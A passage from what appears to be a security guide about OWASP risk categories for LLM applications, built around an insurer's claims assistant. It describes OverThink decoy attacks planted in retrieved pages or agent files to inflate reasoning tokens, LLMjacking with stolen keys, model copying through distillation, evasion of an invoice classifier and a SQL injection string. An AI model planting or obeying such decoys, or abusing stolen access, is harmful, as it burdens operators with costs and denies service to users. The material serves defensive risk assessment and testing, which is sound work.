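Attacks that drive up computing use predate ChatGPT. In 2020, researchers introduced *sponge examples*, inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Against language models, they used unfamiliar strings, which split into more tokens than ordinary words, and inputs that produce much longer outputs. The most effective ones increased energy use 26-fold. On Microsoft's translation service, a 50-character text raised the response time from one millisecond to as much as six seconds. The researchers proposed a simple defence of measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs use and cutting off any input that uses far more.

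OverThink attacks reasoning models through a web page or document that the application will retrieve, so the attacker doesn't have to send the application anything. The attacker edits the page or document to add a *decoy*, a harmless puzzle with an invented reason to solve it. When a user asks a normal question, the model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then gives a normal answer.

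Decoy problems that people find easier can make a model use more tokens. Sudoku puzzles took three reasoning models an average of 21,080 tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that long tasks with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep going back over its work. They mostly used problems about choosing the best moves between states with different rewards. In one example, a user asked in what year the first human landed on Mars, and the decoy told the model to include the word "true" in its answer if a certain value was above seven. The reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624, and the model still correctly answered that nobody has landed there.

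They tested a general-purpose decoy on nine models. For six of them, the table gives the average number of reasoning tokens without and with the attack. FreshQA questions came with a long Wikipedia article and SQuAD questions with a short passage, while the murder mysteries required several steps of deduction.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
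| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The study's headline figure, a 46-fold increase, is so high largely because the starting number was small. The decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning in every test, so the multiple depended mainly on how much reasoning the question needed without the decoy. The number of added tokens is more useful for budgeting than the multiple. At $15 per million tokens, 7,000 more would add about ten cents to a question that normally costs the insurer three cents.

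An attacker can make the model use more reasoning tokens by tailoring the decoy to the surrounding text. The most effective tailored decoy raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, about 28 times the usual amount.

Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues also say that the price per token rose more than 16-fold between these two models, but they seem to have compared an input price with an output price, which would exaggerate the rise.

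The attack also worked on coding agents, through decoys in the files that agents read before they start. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 12.7 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Claude Code. (The study's abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, which its results table doesn't support.) Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is more robust, but the agents also wrote extra files to solve the puzzle, and total output roughly quadrupled in both Codex and Claude Code.

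Other attacks on reasoning length generally need more access or more attempts. Kumar and colleagues describe one that adds a suffix to the prompt and produces up to nine times as many reasoning steps, but the attacker needs the model's weights to find the suffix. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to robots whose models read text in front of the camera, where the delay can matter more than the cost of the extra reasoning. Arbitrary text didn't reliably cause long reasoning, but combining a numerical scenario, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a formatting rule worked much better than any single sentence.

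### Defences against long reasoning

Kumar and colleagues tried three prompt-injection detectors, and none flagged the decoys, which contain nothing forbidden. Rewriting the retrieved text before the model read it worked better. With the general-purpose decoy, reasoning fell to half its normal length, and with the tailored one it was only 1.5 times normal. Kumar and colleagues still call the common defences largely ineffective, partly because accuracy fell. But the accuracy figures in this test are too erratic to support firm conclusions, since accuracy was 60% without an attack and 100% with one.

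A limit on reasoning tokens works even if no one recognises the decoy. However, a model may reach the limit while still working on the puzzle, so the customer gets an incomplete or empty answer that the insurer still pays for. The insurer could also set the limit according to how hard the question is. It should judge difficulty from the customer's question alone, because an attacker who controls a retrieved document could make an easy question look hard.

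### Stolen access to models

A thief with the insurer's key can call the hosting company directly, bypassing the assistant's request limits and token budgets. The cloud security company Sysdig calls this *LLMjacking*. Sysdig's first report, reposted by Malware News as *LLMjacking*, describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a server with a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and used them to target ten hosted model services.

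Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that attackers had started using stolen credentials to switch on models the victim hadn't enabled. Some wanted free access for themselves, and others sold access to people who lived in sanctioned countries or had been banned by a provider.

Most of the published costs are projections. Sysdig first estimated that an undetected attack could cost more than $46,000 a day, according to MSSP Alert, and later raised the figure to over $100,000. The best evidence of an actual loss is a case in Sysdig's annual threat report, where one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. At that rate, a full day would have cost $240,000, so the estimates may be too low for a determined thief. But this is a single case, reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks, and it doesn't show how often they happen.

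The insurer therefore needs a spending cap on the hosting account itself. It should also restrict the key to the one model the assistant uses and remove any permission to enable others, because a thief doesn't pay the bill and has no reason to choose a cheap model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Training one model on the answers of another is called *distillation*. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OWASP's 2025 entry lists unauthorised distillation as "functional model replication" and separates it from attempts to reconstruct part of the original model from its outputs. It recommends restricting access to token probabilities, because these reveal much more about a model than its text does.

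Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that three Chinese AI laboratories copied capabilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic also claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

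Anthropic makes these claims about its competitors in a post where it also argues for export controls. It cites IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but the post doesn't include the records outsiders would need to check the claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee, which lends the claims some support, although OpenAI is also a competitor. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The fraudulent accounts are easier to object to than distillation itself, which Anthropic calls "a widely used and legitimate training method".

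If the figures are right, a limit on each account does little against copying. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which someone could send in a week without exceeding 100 requests a day. Anthropic says it looks instead for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. These patterns are harder to find when a reseller mixes the copier's traffic with that of ordinary customers. Anthropic reports that one network with more than 20,000 accounts did this.

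The insurer has less to lose, but it would also pay for the copying. A competitor that wanted to copy the assistant's style could ask it 5,000 questions and train its own adapter on the answers. At three cents a question, this would cost the insurer $150, probably too little to trigger a spending alert.

### Testing against an agreed budget

These tests can cause the harm they are meant to detect. Before testing, the insurer and the testers should agree on a maximum spend and set up a separate API key with its own hard spending cap. They also need the hosting company's permission, since a load test can look like an attack. Most of the checks can be done cheaply with a low cap, because a $5 cap uses the same code as a $5,000 cap.

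A conventional load test increases the number of requests until the service slows down. Testers should also increase the number of tokens per minute, using different mixes of low-token and high-token requests. If the hosting company allowed the insurer one million tokens a minute, that would be enough for 113 ordinary questions, but two of the high-token requests would exceed it, so one customer could block all the others.

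To find the worst-case input, testers record the cost of a few hundred ordinary questions and then try to exceed the highest. They can upload very long files, use strings that split into many tokens, ask for exhaustive answers, or hide a Sudoku in a repair invoice. They should take token counts from the hosting company's usage records, because hidden reasoning doesn't appear in the answer. Each input needs several runs, since the amount of reasoning varies. In the robot study, words such as "analysis" and "ethical" in the first 32 output tokens were a sign of long reasoning to come, so testers can save money by ranking candidates on short outputs and running only the best ones in full.

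To test agent loops, testers replace the claims lookup with a fake one that always returns "incomplete, please try again", and count the model calls. The application passes if its code stops the loop at the set number of calls. If the model stops by itself after six attempts, the circuit breaker remains untested, and the model may not stop next time.

To check the cap, testers set it low and try to exceed it, first with requests sent one at a time and then with many sent at once. They also close the browser halfway through a long answer to see whether the model keeps generating text that the insurer pays for. They then use the test key from outside the application, as a thief would, and check that the hosting account's cap still stops them.

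The loss is the rate of spending multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. At $10,000 an hour, the rate in Sysdig's case, an alert after ten minutes and a person who cancels the key 20 minutes later would limit the loss to $5,000. With only a daily cost report, the loss could reach $240,000 before anyone noticed. Testers can measure the delay by deliberately exceeding a small budget, preferably in the middle of the night, and telling only the manager who approved the test when it will happen.

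### Loops, popular products and copied models

Suppose a software update garbles the claim records, and the assistant repeats the lookup 200 times for every customer who asks about a claim. A thousand such customers would cost the insurer about $32,000, with no attacker involved. This should count as unbounded consumption, because OWASP's 2025 definition depends on whether the application allows uncontrolled use, and a circuit breaker would stop the loop whether or not an attacker caused it. Poisoning, by contrast, requires someone to corrupt the data deliberately.

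A large bill isn't necessarily a sign of an incident. If a million customers each ask one question after a storm, the insurer pays $30,000, the same as if a script asked the question a million times. The storm bill isn't an incident, because the insurer chose to offer that service. An application with no cap still has the vulnerability, though, and the insurer may only discover it during a busy week. Alerts based only on total spending can't distinguish the two cases, but alerts based on spending per customer can, unless the script's owner has thousands of accounts.

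Model copying could also count as Sensitive Information Disclosure, since a model's behaviour is proprietary and its answers reveal that behaviour to a competitor. OWASP's choice of Unbounded Consumption makes sense when each answer is harmless and someone can imitate the model only by collecting many of them. If the answers also contain customers' details that the adapter memorised from old claim letters, both categories apply. Stealing the adapter file from a badly protected server fits disclosure better, because the thief runs no inference and token limits would not prevent the download.

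## The OWASP AI Exchange: setting priorities for one system

The insurer can't work on every category at once. The order of the Top 10 reflects votes and incidents from LLM applications in general, so it is only a rough guide to where the insurer should start with its own assistant. The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, helps an organization set priorities for a single system. Rob van der Veer, an editor of security standards, founded it in 2022.

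The OWASP AI Exchange offers more than 300 pages of free material by over 170 authors, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The material covers every kind of AI, including fraud detectors, image recognition and systems that follow hand-written rules. The authors revise it continuously instead of publishing editions. They have contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act.

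The Exchange's "priorities" are a method that each organisation uses to rank threats for itself. The overview contains no fixed ranking, and the closest it comes is calling prompt injection "the key threat in most agentic AI systems".

### Threats, assets and harms

The Exchange divides threats by how the attacker gets in:

- *Input threats* come through ordinary use of the model. The attacker sends input and reads the output, as in prompt injection or copying a model through its answers.
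- *Development-time threats* arise while people collect data and train or obtain a model. Poisoned claim letters are an example.
- *Conventional runtime threats* reach the running system by another route, such as breaking into a server to read customers' questions.

It also distinguishes six kinds of harm. Three are leaks of training data, the model itself, and input or retrieved text. In the fourth, an attacker changes the model's behaviour to deceive users, and in the fifth, an attacker stops the model from working properly. The sixth is damage to anything in the system that isn't specific to AI.

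The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* limits the project to threats to AI systems. A chatbot's wrong answer is outside that scope if no attacker caused it, so the insurer has to assess most of Misinformation (LLM07:2026) separately. The Exchange's *General controls* allows for this assessment by recommending that organisations consider the risks their AI poses to others, such as unfair treatment, as well as attacks on it.

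A matrix links each threat to the asset it affects, the harm it causes, and the attacker's way in. The table places four of the 2026 categories in this matrix, based on OWASP's definitions.

| 2026 category | Threats in the matrix | Asset and harm | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Disclosure in output, model inversion, membership inference | Training data leaks | Use of the model |
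| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Development-time data leak | Training data leaks | Engineering environment |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Input data leak | Model input leaks | Any part of the running system |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Data poisoning, direct model poisoning | Model behaviour changes | Engineering environment |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Runtime model poisoning | Model behaviour changes | Break-in to the deployed model |
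| Supply Chain | Supply-chain model poisoning | Model behaviour changes | Supplier |
| Supply Chain | Generic supply-chain threats | Any asset, any harm | Ordinary software and services |
| Unbounded Consumption | AI resource exhaustion | Model becomes unavailable | Use of the model |
| Unbounded Consumption | Model exfiltration | Model leaks | Use of the model |

(Model inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's output. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.)

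The Exchange's own mapping to the 2026 list is narrower. It links Unbounded Consumption only to resource exhaustion and describes input data leaks as "Not covered in LLM top 10". That remark seems to conflict with the 2026 definition of disclosure, which includes logs and the arguments a model passes to its tools. The remark may be left over from a mapping to an earlier edition.

The text version of the matrix has no row for forged passages in a document store. The Exchange covers them elsewhere, as manipulation of *augmentation data*, its term for whatever an application adds to the model's input. Someone working through the matrix row by row could therefore miss this attack, which needs only five planted texts.

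### The risk analysis, step by step

The Exchange's risk analysis has ten steps, starting with identifying threats. The insurer answers questions such as who trains the model, who runs it, whether the application adds text to the input and whether the model can trigger actions. Each answer adds or removes threats. The insurer then drops any that would not cause harm it cares about. In the Exchange's example, an agent reads untrusted text. If the owner is worried only about leaks of company data and the agent cannot send data out, the owner can leave prompt injection untreated. This reasoning holds only if the owner has found every way data could leave, such as through the web address of an image, which the EchoLeak attack used.

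Next, the insurer estimates likelihood and impact. The factors for likelihood include the attacker's access, skill, budget and motive, the risk of getting caught, the number of potential attackers, and data on past incidents and attempts. Motive depends heavily on the setting. The Exchange points out that a patient who photographs a rash normally gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis, but might if a faked skin disease could bring compensation from a restaurant. The insurer's customers often have a motive because a wrong answer can be worth money to them.

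The insurer then chooses a treatment for each risk:

- *Mitigate* it, for example by fixing the claims lookup.
- *Transfer* it, for example by buying cyber insurance.
- *Avoid* it, by removing claim lookups from the assistant.
- *Accept* it, as the insurer might with a competitor copying the style of its letters.

(The Exchange also lists transfer learning as a way to transfer risk. This looks like a mix-up, since transfer learning is a technique for reusing a trained model and doesn't make anyone else bear the loss.)

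The insurer keeps a *risk register* to communicate and monitor these decisions. It lists each risk with its severity, treatment, owner and status. The insurer also assigns responsibility for each threat. For example, the insurer has to fix the lookup, while the hosting company has to protect the weights on its servers. The insurer then uses audits or other evidence to check that suppliers meet their responsibilities. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the insurer can accept the risk, add its own protection or stop using the supplier.

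The insurer selects controls only after that, weighing the cost of each against the risk it would remove. The Exchange recommends starting with the highest risks and with cheap, quick improvements. The last three steps are to accept the risk that remains, maintain the controls, and repeat the assessment as threats change.

The insurer can't sensibly decide whether to accept a risk before it knows what a control would cost, so in practice it will have to move back and forth between these steps rather than follow them in order.

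### Two systems and two orders

Suppose the insurer also has a classifier for repair invoices, which its own staff trained on 200,000 old ones. Every night, an employee copies the day's scanned invoices to a computer with no network connection, where the classifier's only output is a label for each one: "pay", "check" or "refer to the fraud team".

This system faces *evasion* attacks, which have no entry on the LLM Top 10. In an evasion attack, someone crafts input data that makes a model reach the wrong decision. Here, that input could be an invoice with a layout that the classifier nearly always labels "pay".

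The table gives an invented probability that a harmful event happens in a year, an invented loss if it does, and the expected annual loss, which is the product of the two. The fault in the claims lookup is still present.

| Threat | Claims assistant: chance × loss | Expected loss | Invoice classifier: chance × loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 30% × $400,000 | $120,000 | 0.5% × $400,000 | $2,000 |
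| Supply Chain | 5% × $500,000 | $25,000 | 2% × $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 40% × $30,000 | $12,000 | 10% × $1,000 | $100 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 2% × $150,000 | $3,000 | 5% × $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Evasion | Not applicable | None | 20% × $200,000 | $40,000 |

Prompt injection has no row because its main effect on the assistant would be the disclosure in the first row, and a separate row would count that loss twice.

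Disclosure is the assistant's biggest risk, because thousands of customers can reach the faulty lookup. The classifier reveals only a label, so a thief would have to take the old invoices themselves from the building. Poisoning is the assistant's smallest risk but the classifier's second biggest, after evasion. An employee who relabelled one firm's old invoices as "pay" could profit from the next version of the classifier for years. A malicious package could damage the classifier but couldn't send anything out, and an overload would only delay the post.

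The 2026 list ranks the four categories in the order disclosure, supply chain, poisoning and consumption, which fits neither system. It also omits the classifier's biggest risk, because OWASP didn't write the list for systems of this kind.

Controls also change the order. Suppose a check on claim numbers cuts the chance of disclosure from 30% to 2%, reducing the expected loss to $8,000. Suppose also that a spending cap limits a runaway bill to $500, reducing that expected loss to $200. Supply chain is then the assistant's biggest risk, although nothing about the packages has changed. If the cap takes an hour to set up, the insurer should add it on the first day, even though consumption was only the third-largest risk.

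### How testing revises the estimates

Tests can replace some of these guesses with evidence. The testing chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange combines conventional penetration tests, checks of the model's ordinary performance (which can reveal poisoning), and attacks through the model's input. It also ties test results to the risk analysis, so a prompt-injection test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to try the attack. The same successful attack can therefore count as a failure for the claims assistant but be acceptable for a recipe chatbot.

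Testers should assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test. The chapter therefore rates the likelihood as high for a system that takes input directly from the public, even for obscure attacks. Testers may also take into account an alert that lets staff respond in time, which could turn a failure into a pass.

A test also needs evidence that it could have detected a problem. When testers compare accounts with different permissions, for example, the chapter has them first confirm that the permitted user's query finds the restricted document. If it doesn't, the query may be at fault, and the other user's empty result isn't evidence that the access controls work.

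For evasion, the chapter describes several ways to search for inputs that fool a model. Testers can use the model's weights, work only from its outputs, develop attacks on a substitute model, or use knowledge of the subject to choose promising changes to an input. In one example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the search that uses the weights, because an attacker is very unlikely to steal them, and finds nothing harmful in a search that uses only outputs. The tester then trains a substitute on a database of horse pictures, finds images that fool it, and tries them on the real model. The system fails the test because one of these images causes unacceptable harm.

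The invoice classifier could fail in the same way. A dishonest repair firm sees only which of its own invoices the insurer pays without questions, perhaps a few a week, so it would learn slowly by trial and error. But if it could collect a few thousand invoices with known outcomes, it could train a substitute classifier and test fake invoices on that first. The insurer should raise its 20% estimate if testers managed this in two days, and could lower the estimate if they failed after a serious attempt.

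### Rank, risk and severity

People often use "priority" for a category's rank, the risk to one system and the severity of one finding, but one of these can be high while another is low. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks second on the 2026 list, and that rank applies to LLM applications in general. The expected loss of $120,000 is an estimate for one assistant at one insurer. The severity of the faulty lookup, a single finding, describes how bad that flaw is.

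Suppose a tester finds a flaw in one of the classifier's packages that lets anyone on the network take over the computer. The severity is very high, but the risk is small as long as the computer has no network connection. If someone plugs in a cable to install an update, the risk rises, although the severity and category rank stay the same. If the tester reported only the severity, the insurer's engineers would fix the classifier first, while customers could still read one another's claims.

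### Scoring the severity of one finding

For ordinary software, security teams usually score severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS for agentic applications. Version 0.8, which has the AI Exchange among its co-publishers, came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

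AIVSS starts from the CVSS base score and adds an *uplift* for features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging. An assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. Then

uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

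AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation (the default), 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

Suppose the faulty lookup has a base score of 7.0. The claims assistant is barely an agent, so an assessor might give it half a point for each of six factors, a total of 3. The uplift is 3 × 0.3 × 0.97, or about 0.9, which raises the score to 7.9. If the assistant could also approve small payments and remember earlier conversations, the total might be 5 and the score 8.5. Both scores are in the "High" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9.

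The uplift matters most for flaws with low base scores, because they can rise further before reaching 10. In OWASP's example, a flaw rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent in such cases, because patching the flaw alone would leave most of the risk.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, so the result can be lower than the CVSS score. With strong mitigation, no finding can score above 6.7, which is "Medium", even if its base score is 10. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, an assessor's opinion of the mitigations can affect the score more than the severity of the flaw does.

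### False precision

A common objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look like measurements. The objection is strongest against scales that only rank things, such as the 1-to-5 ratings of likelihood and impact that many companies multiply together. Suppose a likelihood of 5 means once a month and 1 means once a century, while an impact of 1 means $1,000 and 5 means $10 million. A monthly $1,000 loss and a once-a-century $10 million loss then both score 5, but the first costs $12,000 a year and the second an average of $100,000.

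OWASP accepts part of this objection. It tells users of AIVSS not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are "Critical". But it tells them to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, which are in different bands, so the false precision remains at the edges of the bands. For a flaw with a base score of 6.5, a factor total of 1 gives 6.8 ("Medium") and a total of 1.5 gives 7.0 ("High"), so two assessors who disagree by half a point on one factor would put it in different bands.

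Expected losses avoid the problem with the scales, because chances and dollars can be multiplied meaningfully, but the inputs are still guesses. If each expected loss in the table could be three times too high or too low, two of them could swap places unless one is more than nine times the other. The insurer therefore can't be sure that the assistant's supply chain risk ($25,000) is bigger than its consumption risk ($12,000). But disclosure outranks poisoning by a factor of 40 for the assistant, and poisoning outranks disclosure by a factor of ten for the classifier, so errors of that size wouldn't change the main difference between the two systems.

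The usual reply to the objection is that people can challenge and revise an explicit estimate, whereas "disclosure feels like the big one" gives them nothing to check. People can also use the estimates to see which disagreements would change the ranking. If the other estimates stay the same, disclosure ranks above supply chain as long as its chance is more than 6.25% a year. A manager who would put that chance at 15% instead of 30% would therefore get the same order.

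The reply is convincing only if people revise the numbers. An estimate left in a risk register for two years, with no range or reason beside it, is arguably worse than "we don't know", because readers may take it for a finding. The insurer should record a range and a reason for each estimate, and round the results heavily.

An average loss also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. The assistant's supply chain risk is a 5% chance of losing half a million dollars. A small insurer might not survive that loss, though a large one could absorb it. The Exchange's testing chapter warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they seldom occur in tests, and the same caution applies here. A small insurer could reasonably address the supply chain risk first, even before disclosure.

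## Comparison with the web application lists

The claims assistant runs on a website, so the insurer's engineers have probably worked for years with OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. OWASP dates the first edition to 2003 (Steve Wilson gives 2001, which may refer to a draft), and the eighth came out in 2025. Like the LLM list, it has ten numbered categories with a year after each number, but OWASP ranks the categories in the two lists on very different evidence.

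### How OWASP builds the web list

The smallest unit on the web list is a type of flaw from the CWE catalogue, such as CWE-89, SQL injection. For the current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), OWASP asked testing companies how many applications they had tested each year and how many of those they had found to contain at least one instance of each flaw type. The answers covered more than 2.8 million applications and 589 flaw types.

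OWASP then sorted the flaw types into categories. The ten categories on the list contain 248 flaw types, from five in Software Supply Chain Failures to OWASP's limit of 40 in Broken Access Control. OWASP groups flaws by cause where possible, because that makes it easier to advise developers on how to fix them.

For each flaw type, the basic measure is

incidence rate = applications with at least one instance / applications tested for it.

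If testers check 1,000 applications for SQL injection and find it in 30, the rate is 3%, even if one of the 30 has it in 4,000 places. OWASP's *導入* (2021), the introduction to the previous edition, explains why each application counts only once. An attacker needs only one instance, and adding up instances would make the results of automated tools outweigh those of human testers, who find a wider range of flaws. A tool reports every instance it finds, while a person who sees the same mistake three or four times stops and writes it up as a general problem.

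To estimate how serious a flaw type is, OWASP uses about 175,000 records from the CVE catalogue. Their CVSS scores have separate parts for how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much technical damage it does. OWASP averages each part for each flaw type and combines the averages with the test data. The CVE records and the test data describe different software, because CVE records cover published products, while testers also examine applications that a company built for itself. The scores also come from two versions of CVSS. Impact scores are almost 1.5 points higher on average in the newer version, so having mostly recent records can make a flaw type look more damaging.

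In both 2021 and 2025, OWASP chose eight categories from test data and two from a survey of practitioners. It used the survey because test data describe the past, and it can take years to develop a reliable way to test large numbers of applications for a new weakness. In 2021, the survey's top choice was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The second choice, outdated components, had already qualified on the data, so the other place went to the third choice, poor logging. In 2025, OWASP moved request forgery into Broken Access Control.

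OWASP calls the final order risk-based but doesn't give a formula for it, and the published averages don't explain it. In 2025, Broken Access Control ranked first with an average incidence rate of 3.73%, while Cryptographic Failures ranked fourth with a slightly higher rate of 3.80%. Exploit and impact scores can't fully explain the order either, because Software Supply Chain Failures has the highest of both but ranks third. Broken Access Control may rank first partly because it has more flaw types than any other category, but Security Misconfiguration ranks second with only 16 flaw types and an average incidence rate of 3.00%.

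### A share of applications and a count of incidents

The incidence rate has a known denominator, the number of applications tested, but the incident record behind the LLM list does not. A count of 300 prompt injections could come from 1,000 applications or a million. If twice as many companies launched chatbots, the count could double without any change in the risk to each company.

Even for ordinary software, some rankings use counts. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a list that uses the same flaw types as OWASP's web list but ranks them using 39,080 CVE records published over one year. How hard researchers look for a flaw affects such a count much more than it affects the share of tested applications that have it.

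Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes the 3.73% figure for Broken Access Control alongside another OWASP statement that 100% of tested applications had some form of it. Both figures need some care, because a percentage can mislead if its denominator is unclear.

The 3.73% is almost certainly an average of the rates for the 40 separate flaw types, although OWASP describes it as the share of applications with one or more of them. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (rprescottstearns, 2026) reposts figures with a maximum rate of 20.15% for this category. If each of the 40 types occurred independently in 3.73% of applications, the share with at least one would be 1 − 0.9627⁴⁰, or about 78%. Flaws tend to cluster in badly built applications, so the real share is probably lower, but still far above 3.73%.

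The 100% may be a wording error, and OWASP may have meant that testers checked every application for broken access control. The reposted figures for Broken Access Control list a maximum coverage of 100%, where coverage is the share of applications that testers checked for a flaw type. In 2021, OWASP wrote that 94% of applications "were tested for some form of injection", but the Japanese version of the same page said that 94% had an injection problem.

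Average coverage was about 43%, so testers checked fewer than half of the applications for a typical flaw type in this category. The sample also leaves out applications that nobody tests, which may well be less secure.

OWASP could use incidence rates for parts of the LLM list. For example, testers can check whether an application's lookup returns someone else's claim, and OWASP could report the share of tested applications where this happens. Prompt injection is harder to measure this way, because an attacker with enough attempts can probably get almost any model to do something its developer didn't intend. The rate would then be close to 100% and of little use. A more useful measure would fix the goal and the effort, such as the share of applications in which testers obtained another customer's data within 300 attempts.

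One advantage of incident counts is that at least some of the records behind the LLM list describe real harm, whereas an incidence rate measures only how common a flaw is.

The web list also depends less on opinion. Its survey determines only two places, whereas votes carry three quarters of the weight on the LLM list. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* reports that the 2025 survey covered 221 security experts, compared with about 29 for the LLM list. A random sample of 221 has a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points, compared with 18 for a sample of 29.

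### Ancestors of the four categories

**Disclosure.** The 2017 web list had a category called Sensitive Data Exposure, which OWASP renamed Cryptographic Failures in 2021. OWASP's *A02:2021* (2021) calls the old name "more of a broad symptom rather than a root cause". The new name points developers to weak or missing encryption. Flaws that simply show data to the wrong person are now part of Broken Access Control, so if the claims lookup returned a stranger's medical report, a web tester would file it there.

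The LLM list still names the symptom, which has some advantages because data can leak from an assistant in ways that neither web category describes well. A model may recite a memorised policy number without any broken permission check, and an observer can guess a topic from packet sizes without breaking the encryption. But a tester who reports "sensitive information disclosure" still has to identify the cause so that engineers know what to repair.

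**Supply chain.** OWASP's 2013 edition introduced Using Components with Known Vulnerabilities. OWASP renamed the category Vulnerable and Outdated Components in 2021, when it ranked sixth, and Software Supply Chain Failures in 2025, when it ranked third. Checking for known vulnerabilities would have been little help against the LiteLLM attack, because the version the attackers uploaded on 24 March was new and had no known vulnerability at the time. The 2025 category also covers build systems and distribution, through which that attack came.

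Supply chain had the fewest occurrences of any category in the 2025 test data, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing for it, but voters overwhelmingly named it a top concern. Its rise may also be partly due to a change in scoring. In 2021, OWASP had no CVE records for the category's flaw types, so it assigned a default of 5.0 for both exploitability and impact. By 2025 the category had actual scores, which were the highest on the list. LLM04:2026 extends the category to models, datasets and adapters.

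**Consumption.** Denial of Service was on the 2004 list, but OWASP later dropped it. In its notes on both recent editions, OWASP gives denial of service as an example of a symptom, so a list organised by causes has no obvious place for it. But eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* notes that Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, the new tenth category, can lead to denial of service. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reports that OWASP also considers a lack of application resilience important, though it didn't make the top ten.

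A closer match is on OWASP's 2023 list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Its fourth entry, Unrestricted Resource Consumption, covers computing power and outside services that charge per request, such as text messages. A company whose login page sends a text for every attempt has the same problem as the insurer, on a smaller scale. Too many requests can leave the insurer with a $30,000 bill even if the claims assistant stays up, whereas an ordinary web page costs almost nothing to serve, so the worst result is usually that the site goes down.

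The web category nearest to poisoning is Software or Data Integrity Failures, which OWASP introduced in 2021. It covers programs that accept code or data without checking for tampering, including programs that load saved objects unsafely. A pickle file that runs an attacker's code when someone opens it fits this category exactly.

An integrity check can also detect that someone has swapped the insurer's adapter for another file, but not that a customer has written the same odd sentence in 20 complaints, because the complaints are genuine and nobody has altered them since they arrived. The harm comes from what a model learns from them. A conventional web application doesn't learn from its data, so the web list is only a partial predecessor.

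### SQL injection and prompt injection

Engineers who know the web list may assume that prompt injection is a new form of SQL injection with a similar repair. Suppose the claims lookup builds its database command by pasting the claim number into a template:

`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '[claim number]'`

If the number is 4711, the database returns claim 4711. But if an attacker supplies `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after the x ends the number early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the attacker gets everybody's claims.

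A *parameterised query* first sends the database the command, with a placeholder for the number. The database works out which operation to perform before it receives the number, so no text sent as the number can change the command. It only compares that text with the numbers in the table. Given the same attack, the database now looks for a claim whose number is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

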